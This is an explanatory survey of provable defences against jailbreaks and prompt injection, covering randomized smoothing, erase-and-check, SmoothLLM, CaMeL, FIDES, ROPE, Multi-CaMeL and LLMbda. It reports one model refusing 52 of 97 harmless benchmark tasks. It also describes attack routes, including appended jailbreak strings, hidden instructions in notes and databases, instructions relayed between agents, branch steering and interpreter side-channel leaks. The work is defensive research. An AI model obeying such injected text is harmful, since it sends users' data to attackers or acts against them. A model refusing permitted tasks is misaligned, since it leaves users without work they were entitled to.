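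A verification tool's proof is reliable only if the tool works correctly. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but that benchmark contains almost no known counterexamples that would expose a false proof, and ACT made ten errors elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no errors, although its two developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it in two months. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

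### Randomized smoothing

Verification tools examine a network's weights, which becomes impractical as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by only running the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s* to every pixel of each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the method's exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

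Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The majority label then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

radius = (*s*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *s* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the two conversions give 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

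The proof compares the cloud of noisy copies before and after an attacker changes the image. A change of distance *d* shifts the cloud by *d* but keeps its shape, so the two clouds overlap. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the shift, where *p*A falls to Φ(1.28 − *d*/*s*) and *p*B rises to Φ(−1.28 + *d*/*s*). At *d* = 0.64 both equal one half, and at any shorter distance the original label is still the more probable. Every other classifier with the same starting *p*A and *p*B does at least as well. The proof covers every classifier and every direction of change, so it holds however the attacker found the change.

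The system has to estimate *p*A by sampling, so the certificate holds at a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p*A is at least 99.7% at 95% confidence, and the radius for *s* = 0.5 is about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 2.0, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by less than 50%.

These distances are small. On an image with 150,528 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.64 lets an attacker change every value by only 0.0016, less than half of one brightness step on an ordinary screen. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photos, against changes shorter than 0.5.

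### From pixels to words

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains, because nobody can add 0.1 to a word. The defence it proposes removes random parts of the text instead. Suppose that a filter sees copies of a 100-word message, each with only ten randomly chosen words left in. If an attacker replaces any three words, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

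(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 72.7%.

The replacements can therefore affect at most 27.3% of the copies. If the filter flags more than 77.3% of the copies of the original message, it will still flag more than half after any three replacements. This certificate holds whichever words the attacker chooses. Its weakness is that the filter has to recognise a harmful message from a tenth of its words.

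Erase-and-check covers added tokens, such as the strings that GCG appends to a harmful request, rather than replaced ones. To resist any added string of up to *d* tokens, the defence deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to *d*, and runs a filter on the full prompt and each shortened version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the added string cannot reduce the detection rate below the filter's rate on plain requests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports the original paper's certified accuracies as 92% and 99% for two filters.

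The guarantee covers every added string, but it is only statistical for the requests themselves. If the filter misses a reworded request, erase-and-check misses it too, and Young's comparison showed that a filter can do much worse on new prompts than on public ones.

The method also needs far more computation if the attacker can put tokens anywhere. The filter runs 21 times for a 20-token ending, but it would have to run 166,751 times for three tokens scattered through a 100-token prompt. Each extra run is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 21 runs would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The true figure would be lower because the shortened versions resemble one another.

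### SmoothLLM and its assumption

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers amount to a jailbreak. Its certificate assumes that an attack string always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed, a property called *k*-instability.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this in November 2025 on two open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna. They changed increasing numbers of characters in attacks from GCG and PAIR. The attack success rate (ASR) fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with characters changed one by one, it followed the curve

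ASR(*k*) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013.

The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks would still succeed no matter how many characters were changed, so on this curve the original assumption is false for every *k*. PAIR's attacks generally lost their effect more slowly and levelled off at a higher success rate, because they are written in ordinary language and still work with a few typing errors.

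Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters succeeds with probability at most *ε*. The chance *α* that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model is then at least

(1 − *ε*) × the probability that at least *k* changes land in the attack string.

In the paper's example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The curve gives *k* = 6 for an *ε* of 5%. At least six changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so *α* is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. With ten copies, the majority vote stops the attack more than 99.99% of the time, above the paper's target of 95%.

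That bound depends on the measured curve, which applies to one model, one kind of attack and one way of altering characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that users would have to remeasure the curve for their own threat model. They also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, an assumption that has failed for many other defences.

The curve is also an average over many strings, while the formula requires *ε* for the specific string the attacker sends. If 5% of strings survive any alteration and the rest survive none, that 5% will get past the vote every time, however many copies the defence makes. An attacker who tests strings in advance would keep only those.

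Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered copy, for example by correcting its spelling or paraphrasing it, before the model answers. They prove that, for any defence of this type, *N* copies stop an attack with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

*α* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*N*).

For a 95% guarantee, *α* has to be at least 88.7% with ten copies, or 62.2% with 100. The theorem shows that voting amplifies whatever tendency a single copy has, so a jailbreak that gets past 60% of altered copies wins a vote among 100 copies about 97% of the time. In randomized smoothing, a measurement on the original image limits how much the result can change for any nearby image. But for these jailbreak defences, *α* has to be measured on the attack itself, so a developer can't know it for attacks that don't exist yet.

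Pratap and colleagues tested such defences on six open models, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreaks written in fluent language. The jailbreaks were already public and had not been adapted to the defences. Their success rate against erase-and-check was the same however many tokens it deleted, because they contain no separate string to delete. In one case study, changing characters at random raised the success rate. The theorems behind both defences remain true, but these attacks don't meet the theorems' conditions.

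### Proofs from a model's internals

Another way to reduce the computation a proof needs is to work out how the model reaches its answers and base the proof on that. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a list. With 64 possible numbers, a computer can run the model on all 16.8 million lists of four, but there are about 10¹⁸ lists of ten. A proof based on how the model compares numbers can cover all of them without running the model on each one.

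The team tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Each proof gives a minimum accuracy over all possible lists, so it covers every input but allows some errors. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise in the weights with no describable pattern. A short proof has to use the worst case for each piece of noise, and together these worst cases loosen the bound.

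Work in 2026 has extended this approach, though still to narrow claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer responsible for one task and uses a solver to check claims about it over a finite list of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) moves to a real language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. Its certificates concern attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the model draws on, and cover all internal states within a small distance of those produced by a given text. The tests on GPT-2's second layer covered 12 attention units at eight positions in each of five texts, or 480 certificates for each distance tested. The certificates describe intermediate steps in the first two layers, so they don't guarantee anything about the model's replies.

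*Certified Mechanistic Edits* certifies edits that remove a skill from a small model while preserving others. For each claim, it also runs an attack to find the smallest change that breaks the claim. If, for example, the proof holds up to a distance of 0.1 and an attack succeeds at 0.3, the true limit lies between them. Running an attack alongside the proof is useful for any certificate. A wide gap means either the proof is too cautious or the attack is too weak, and an attack that succeeds inside the certified distance exposes an error in the proof.

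### Which prompts mean the same thing?

The main obstacle to certifying language models against jailbreaks is defining the set of inputs, and faster tools would not remove it. The set of all prompts up to a certain length is easy to define but far too large. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every prompt. A proof over so many inputs is practical only if the set has a structure the proof can use, such as "this sentence with any three words replaced".

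A developer usually wants to cover every prompt with a certain harmful meaning, but that set has no agreed formal boundary. Suppose a chat model must not reveal how a novel ends. The set clearly includes "How does it end?" and the same question in Welsh. It is less clear whether the set should include a request for the opening line of a sequel, or five separate questions about which characters are still alive. People would disagree about such cases, and a proof requires a definite answer for each.

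Researchers often use distance between embeddings as a proxy for difference in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP starts with sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. It converts misspelt and paraphrased versions of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains them. A verification tool must then prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

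α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 39% and refuting 61%, but neither result translates directly into a fact about sentences. A refutation is a point in the box that the classifier gets wrong, and there may be no sentence at that point. A proof covers the whole box, but a paraphrase that the designers didn't generate may lie outside it. The proofs also cover only the classifier, with its 4,000 parameters, and not the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers.

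Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks that look for a paraphrase close to the original text on one model, which is used to define "same meaning", but far from it on a second model, the target. For each text, they calculate a number *λ* such that a paraphrase within a small distance *η* of the original on the first model is at most about *η*√*λ* away on the second. If *η* is 0.1 and *λ* is 9, that distance is at most about 0.3, and a classifier whose decision boundary is further away than that should keep its answer.

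The calculation approximates paraphrasing as smooth movement in a limited number of directions. It also assumes that the first model represents meaning accurately. If that model places a harmful paraphrase far from the original, the paraphrase falls outside the certified set, and the guarantee does not stop an attacker from using it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. Its users still have to define the range of inputs. Engineers can do this for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, because physics and air traffic rules limit what those numbers can be. For a chat model, they can define a range of spelling mistakes or word replacements and prove that a filter withstands them all, but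 an attacker can still make the same request in wording outside that range.

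## Can an agent be built so that the wording of an attack does not matter?

Designers can assume that an agent's model will sometimes obey hidden instructions, and limit what the agent can do when that happens. They then don't have to define every wording of a hostile request. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) quotes an article that describes this approach as treating language models as untrusted components within a secure software framework.

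The assumption is realistic because a model receives the user's request and outside text, such as a web page, as one stream of tokens, and has to work out which parts are instructions. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Florian Tramèr, who helped design a system of this kind called CaMeL, says models have become better at this but are still "very, very far from being reliable".

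### Non-interference

The strongest property that designers aim for is non-interference, which means that untrusted data has no effect on protected actions. Let *t* be the trusted input, such as the user's request, and *u* the untrusted input, such as emails and web pages. Let *A*(*t*, *u*) be the protected actions the agent takes. The system has non-interference if

*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u*′) for every *t*, *u* and *u*′.

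Because models generate their words partly at random, the equality means that each sequence of protected actions has to be equally likely with *u* and with *u*′.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at a certain restaurant and to summarise its reviews. If the booking is protected, it must be the same whether the reviews are friendly, rude or full of hidden instructions. The summary is unprotected and may change. Rewording an attack cannot change a protected booking, because the definition covers every text the reviews could contain.

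The same definition works for secrets. In that version, changing the secret data must not change anything an outsider can see.

Non-interference also rules out some useful behaviour. If a user asks an agent to pay an attached bill, the payment has to depend on the bill. An agent that treats bills as untrusted and payments as protected can't do this without violating non-interference, so practical systems enforce weaker properties or allow exceptions.

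### One task in CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presented CaMeL. Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). Suppose a user asks CaMeL to email Bob a summary of Monday's meeting notes and adds that Bob's address is in the notes.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the notes, extract Bob's address, summarise the notes, email the summary to that address.
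2. An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the notes and keeps them in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, called the quarantined model, reads the notes and returns an address and a summary. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The address and the summary both derive from the notes, so it treats both as untrusted.
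5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy. For example, the policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts, and require the user's approval for any other address.

Suppose the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox. The program has no step that opens the inbox, so the attack fails whatever its wording.

The attacker might instead get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. This would have worked against Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which had the two models but no policy check. In CaMeL, the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so it requires the user's approval before sending anything.

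### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates two guarantees. The first, control-flow integrity, is that the agent follows a plan determined only by the user's request and other trusted information, so untrusted data can't add a step. The second is that every tool call satisfies the policy, given the recorded origins of the values it uses.

Together these are weaker than non-interference. If the plan includes the line "if the notes mention a deadline, also email Carla", anyone who can edit the notes can decide whether Carla gets an email.

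Both guarantees assume that the user's request is genuine, that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, that the interpreter labels data correctly, and that the policy forbids the harmful actions. Neither covers hostile tool descriptions, because the planning model reads them. Sakib and colleagues found that such descriptions can mislead a model that resists the same text in tool output.

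CaMeL's designers argued for these guarantees but did not prove a theorem about the interpreter. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

### What it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Other teams have measured much larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%).

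Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in AgentDojo's banking setting with GPT-5.2. It completed 66.7% of ordinary tasks with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Each figure comes from three runs of 16 tasks, so the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points. But they got the same 37.5% with a second model, so the checks probably account for much of the loss in that setting.

The results also depend on the model and on how well developers document the tools. CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before receiving any, so it needs the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format to every tool description to get reasonable results, as CaMeL's designers had done. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

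Most of the failures examined came from committing to a plan too early, the same weakness that kept CaMeL from completing any AgentDyn task. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds it needs one.

### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the step-by-step planning of an ordinary agent and controls it with labels. This is information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin or secrecy and blocking actions that would let it flow where a policy forbids. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels:

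- The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted". Anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted.
- The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both.

Two policies use these labels. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The second lets it send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The second policy alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a hijacked agent still can't send a private document to a stranger.

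A developer can also require each call to satisfy only one of the two policies. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the same labels to a command shell for agents, explains that the agent can then send data to unauthorised readers only when no attacker could have influenced the decision.

The obvious way to apply labels is to mark an agent's whole conversation as untrusted once it reads one untrusted email, but the agent can then take no further consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted data in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the contents to another tool without reading them, or query an isolated model about them. It can also open the variable, but the restrictions on untrusted data then apply.

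The isolated model's answer can have a fixed format, such as yes or no, and FIDES records the format in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy may let it influence actions that free text is not allowed to influence. One bit can still matter if the question is whether to pay an invoice. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a given run whether such an exception was harmless or a leak, though they note that FIDES's evaluation didn't use the exception.

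With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. When the policy checks were turned off, attacks succeeded against FIDES and every other planner tested, so the protection came from the policies rather than from hiding data in variables. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when using GPT-4o, and 16% more when using OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

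Costa and colleagues specify that this kind of tracking guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that secret data is never copied into a place where outsiders can read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent reads a confidential diary and then calls the train-booking tool instead of the flight-booking tool, someone who sees which tools it calls learns something about the diary, although no text from it has leaked.

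Full non-interference would close this gap, but it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Costa and colleagues consider explicit secrecy the practical compromise and note that web browsers have adopted it too.

### Users who approve every warning

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user for permission, and the guarantee then depends on the user's answer. CaMeL's designers acknowledge the risk of user fatigue. Willison explains that people who are constantly asked for approval may start to say yes to everything, and he mentions a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

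In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reply that information-flow control reduces the number of warnings. Many commercial agents already ask for approval before consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, for example, asks before every tool call that does more than read. A system that tracks labels has to ask only when it can't show that an action is safe.

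They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals per task. By this measure, earlier comparisons were unfair to secure agents because they counted only the tasks a secure agent completed with no approvals (*k* = 0), but gave the undefended agent unlimited approvals. This explains part of the drop of up to 30% in completed tasks that earlier papers reported on AgentDojo.

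On AgentDojo, adding basic label tracking to an ordinary agent cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. The team's own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model the policies so that it can avoid breaking them. With no approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

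Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This saves effort, but one careless endorsement allows ten actions instead of one. The experiments can't show how often this would happen, because the team counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed the user would grant them all.

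### Checking the source of each value

In the task with Bob's address, CaMeL with the example policy has to ask the user even if the address really is Bob's. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) try to settle more of these cases automatically, using evidence that ordinary software already provides, such as the verified sender of an email.

ROPE accepts values from three kinds of source: the user's request, content from an authenticated source that the user named, and the user's protected records, such as a list of past orders. Before the task begins, a language model called the router reads only trusted input and decides which of these sources may supply each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment.

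The agent then works normally. Whenever it tries to change something or send data, an ordinary program checks each sensitive value *v*. For values that must come from an accepted source, the rule is

allow *v* only if *v* appears whole in a text from a source accepted for this task.

If Bob emailed the notes from his verified address and the user named him as the source, ROPE could accept an address in that email. If the notes are in a file that others can edit, ROPE refuses the address, even though the user named the file.

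Ma and colleagues prove two properties. Origin soundness means that every value that passes this check appears in an accepted source. Paraphrase invariance means that, for a given value, rewording untrusted text never changes ROPE's decision. The second property holds because the router never reads untrusted text and the accepted texts contain none, so rewording it doesn't change anything the check uses. Rewording can still change which actions the agent attempts, including which of several accepted values it uses.

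The proofs assume that the platform's records of origin are truthful, that attackers can't write to the protected records, and that the developers have listed every sensitive value.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 49.6% to 0.3%, while clean utility fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. DRIFT, the next best of the strong defences, had a clean utility of 18.3%. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference to ROPE, but they raised DRIFT's ASR from 7.1% to 28.5% on another model, Qwen3-235B.

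ROPE's performance depends partly on the router. The main results used Claude Opus 4.8. With Gemini-3-Flash, a cheaper model, the attack success rate (ASR) rose to 5.8% because the router relaxed the default rules too often. An attacker can't inject instructions into the router, but the router can still misjudge what the user meant. When the team ignored every decision that relaxed a default rule, the ASR fell to zero with all the routers, but clean utility was only 15.0% to 18.3% with the cheaper ones.

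### When several agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each agent. In their system, one agent coordinated a second that read a database and a third that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider.

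The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted and followed its plan correctly. But the plan required it to insert the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treated that request as a trusted instruction from its user and added the extra email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that for any team of two or more agents, some user request will let untrusted data change an agent's plan if at least one tool returns untrusted data and agents can pass one tool's output to another tool or agent.

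Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions and must not contain anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data that the receiving agent's planning model never sees. The interpreter enforces the separation.

They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. The table shows clean utility on 97 tasks and the attack success rate (ASR) for 949 attacks. "Separate" means that CaMeL protects each agent individually.

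| Model | Utility, no CaMeL | Utility, separate | Utility, Multi-CaMeL | ASR, no CaMeL | ASR, separate | ASR, Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

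The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when agents were protected separately and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents passed from one agent to another as an instruction.

The team concludes that the loss of utility is modest for the strongest models. That is true of the step from separate protection to Multi-CaMeL, but GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 percentage points in total. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its utility fell from 91.1% to 84.4%.

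These experiments used no security policies, so they measure only the effect of fixed plans and separate channels. A deployment that also restricted where data could go would probably complete fewer tasks.

### What an attacker can still do

None of these systems guarantees that a summary is true. An attacker who controls a web page can make the agent describe it falsely or one-sidedly without causing a tool call that the system could block. Across two benchmarks, 51 fixed attacks succeeded against ROPE, and in 23 of them the agent's reply to the user recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. Ma and colleagues say that no defence that checks tool calls can prevent this.

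In another 21 of the 51, the agent took a permitted action with harmful content, such as sending a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. ROPE checked the recipient, who was genuine, but did not restrict the text of the message. Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could certify content as well as identity.

The remaining seven attacks succeeded because the user had let untrusted text alone supply a sensitive value. Refusing such requests also blocks harmless tasks, because the legitimate value often has no other source. In one harmless test, ROPE blocked an electricity bill payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after a ROPE refusal, 83 failed for this kind of reason. Ma and colleagues reply that users can avoid the problem by giving more detail in their requests.

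Garby and colleagues made the opposite choice in their own agent, Randori, whose planning model can endorse untrusted data before seeing it. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs, and in both the user had asked the agent to follow a file's payment instructions. CaMeL's threat model had already excluded this case. Label tracking can't prevent such attacks, because a real bill and a forged one can come from the same source and carry the same label.

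An attacker can also choose among the steps that a plan already contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering. An agent that operates a computer through its screen needs plans with many branches, and a fake button can lead it down a dangerous one. The paper adds redundant checks of what is on the screen as a partial remedy. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) goes further with COBRA, which fixes in advance what each branch may do. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four benchmarks.

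A plan can be broad enough to allow every possible step. When a user asked CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The file's author could then choose every action without the agent leaving its plan. Garby and colleagues saw attacks succeed this way with the policy checks off, so control-flow integrity protects little unless the plan is narrow or a policy backs it up.

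### Side channels and wrong labels

Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to leak through CaMeL's interpreter. In the first, a program changes a public variable only if a secret condition holds. If the condition fails, the program skips the change and the interpreter never marks the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition failed. Security researchers have known about this kind of leak for decades.

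The second leak is in the code around the interpreter, which restarts the program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each run may reveal one bit. One bit is usually tolerable, but repeated runs can reveal the whole secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues reply that Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed runs, so it avoids the second leak, but they accept that it inherits the first.

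Garby and colleagues' remedy is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of non-interference for all programs in the language, including those that models write while the agent is running, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The theorem allows untrusted or secret data to influence whether a program finishes, but it limits what an observer can learn from this. If two runs differ only in data hidden from the observer, the probability of any visible result differs between them by at most the average of their chances of not finishing. For example, if each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, no visible result can be more than 2 percentage points more likely in one run than in the other.

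Randori, which runs on LLMbda, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies enabled. The comparison favours Randori because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Randori's endorsements also weaken protection against untrusted data, although Garby and colleagues prove that they do not weaken the protection of secrets.

A correct interpreter can't compensate for a wrong label. If a developer marks a shared calendar as trusted when strangers can add events to it, the system will treat an attacker's text as trusted even if it enforces its rules correctly. The system can also lose a label by mistake. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL treated untrusted text as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

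The policies can leave gaps too. *Ajar* (2026) measures how much permission a defence grants beyond what the task needs. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, CaMeL left open 16 of 609 "attack sinks", while granting everything needed for only 37 of 92 tasks. It was therefore too permissive in some places and too strict in others. (How developers should write such policies is a separate problem.)

### What a result of zero adds

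An attack success rate of zero on a benchmark is most of the evidence that a filter is secure. The case for the security of a system like CaMeL rests instead on an argument that covers attacks nobody has tried, and the benchmark checks whether the software and its settings match that argument.

In the table for Multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both with Multi-CaMeL and with no CaMeL. By the zero-success bound, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be up to 0.3% in either case. The test results are the same for both systems, but only Multi-CaMeL offers a reason to expect that untried attacks will also fail to add steps to its plans.

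A test can also miss an error in the implementation. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policies on, it blocked all 588 attacks in the runs that finished, even though its interpreter contained both leaks. They found the leaks by studying the interpreter, because AgentDojo's attacks don't exploit them.

Many of those attacks didn't test the policies either. Of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking setting, 97 require an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The fixed plan normally stops these by itself, so only the other 47 test whether the policies work.

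A successful attack is much more informative. When a few attacks got through to GPT-4.1 agents that were protected separately, they showed that the security argument for a single agent didn't extend to a team. Any success against a system with a guarantee means that an assumption is false, the software has a bug, or the attack lies outside what the designers promised, whereas a success against a filter only changes the percentage of attacks that get through.

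Testers of these systems therefore learn little from rewording injections. They can learn more by checking whether every tool's output gets the right label, whether any route to an action bypasses the policy check, and whether labels survive when data passes through strings, files and other agents. A machine-checked proof like LLMbda's saves testers some of the work of checking the interpreter, but they still have to check the labels developers put on each tool and the data the planning model endorses.

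## Can safety requirements be written precisely enough to enforce?

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES enforce whatever policy a developer gives them, so someone still has to write a precise and correct policy. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) quote two rules that benchmarks set for agents. One reads "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" and leaves "unsafe" undefined. The other, from the airline benchmark τ²-Bench, forbids an agent from cancelling a booking once the customer has flown any part of it.

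Only the airline rule is a specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour precise enough that one can check whether a given action meets it. Two programmers who implemented the airline rule separately would write nearly the same test, but for the other rule they would first have to agree on what is unsafe.

### Turning a rule into a check

Suppose the agent cancels bookings by calling a tool, cancel(*b*). Before the tool does anything, the airline's software can apply this test:

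allow cancel(*b*) only if no flight in booking *b* has departed.

The software looks up the departure times in the airline's records and never reads the conversation. Let *x* be all the text the model has read, *M*(*x*) the tool call it requests, *s* the current records and *G* the check. The system then

runs *M*(*x*) if *G*(*M*(*x*), *s*) = allow, and otherwise runs nothing.

An attacker who controls *x* may be able to make the model request any call, but *x* does not affect how *G* treats a given call. A request to cancel a partly flown booking therefore fails whether it results from a jailbreak, a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake.

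This argument assumes that every cancellation goes through the check, that attackers can't alter the records, and that the check is correct. A correct check can be hard to write. To stop an agent from cancelling another customer's ticket, Hong and colleagues added a customer ID to the tool's inputs and compared it with the ticket's owner. But the agent supplies that ID, so an attacker who knows the owner's ID might persuade the agent to enter it. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

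### What benchmarks ask of agents

Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and sorted them by the requirements they state:

| Requirements stated | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Goals with undefined terms, such as "unsafe" | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for one task only | 2 |
| Unclear | 5 |

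So 68 of the 80 (85%) state no requirement that anyone could verify, although they still score agents against some standard. AgentHarm, for example, scores agents on whether they refuse to help forge a passport, but the agents are never told that safety comes before obeying the user. Unwritten standards can also contradict each other. In CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents that manage customer relations, the agent is supposed to refuse to say whether a sales lead is qualified in one task but answer a nearly identical question in another.

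The five benchmarks that give the agent verifiable rules all test a narrow job, such as customer service. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents has such rules. These figures describe what researchers test, and companies may have written better rules for their own products.

### Which requirements a program can enforce

The team then examined the rules for the airline agent in τ²-Bench, the in-car voice assistant in CAR-bench and the medical records assistant in MedAgentBench. MedAgentBench has no safety rules, so the team had language models write some, partly from an automated analysis of how the assistant could cause harm.

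The team had 126 requirements after excluding sentences that weren't requirements for the agent. They judged that symbolic guardrails, which are fixed rules in ordinary program code, could enforce 93 of them (74%). That included 42 of 51 requirements for the airline, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for medical records.

Of the 93, 88 (95%) need only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs, asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue or showing a prewritten reply. The other five, all medical, need rules about the order of events or the flow of information.

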